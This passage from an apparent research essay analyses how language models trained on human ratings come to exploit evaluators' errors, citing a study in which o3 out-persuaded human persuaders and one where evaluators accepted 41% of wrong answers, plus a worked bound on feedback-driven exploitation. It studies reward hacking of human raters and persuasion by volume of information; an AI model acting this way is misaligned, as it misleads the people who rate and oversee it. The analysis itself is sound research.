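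So far, evidence on the direction of the effect is easier to find than evidence on its size. Pretraining clearly makes some exploits easier to learn, but it also makes useful behaviour easier to learn, and we can't tell which effect is larger by listing examples. A fair comparison would train models with different amounts of pretraining on the same human ratings and measure how much of each model's gain in ratings reflected real improvement.

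A model can influence people before it gets any feedback from them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model persuaded real people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. Its lead was statistically significant only when the persuader had been told what the other person knew and wanted. The researchers think o3 succeeded mostly by supplying a lot of information, not by working out what the other person was missing. It may have learned in training that saying more is usually rewarded. If so, a simple habit that works on most people can be more effective than carefully studying the person being persuaded.

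### What feedback still limits

The information limit covers only the part of an error that the system couldn't predict in advance. Suppose people's errors about 1,000 messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system's advance predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with those errors. Without any feedback, the system can pick a message that people overrate by about 1.9 on average. The unpredictable part of each error has a standard deviation of 0.8, so one perfectly informative yes-or-no answer could raise that average by at most 0.94.

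Using a simulator doesn't get around the limit, because the human choices it learned from count as labels. But counting only the feedback from the latest users leaves out that earlier information, which for a language model includes most of the text it was trained on.

Counting feedback rounds is more informative about errors that earlier data can't reveal, such as one person's quirks or people's reactions to a new kind of product. Simulators that make people too similar predict individual quirks especially poorly, so a system would still have to learn those from the person.

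Some exploitable error remains even without feedback. In the main reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training. Less feedback might have prevented that share from rising, but it would not have prevented these initial errors.
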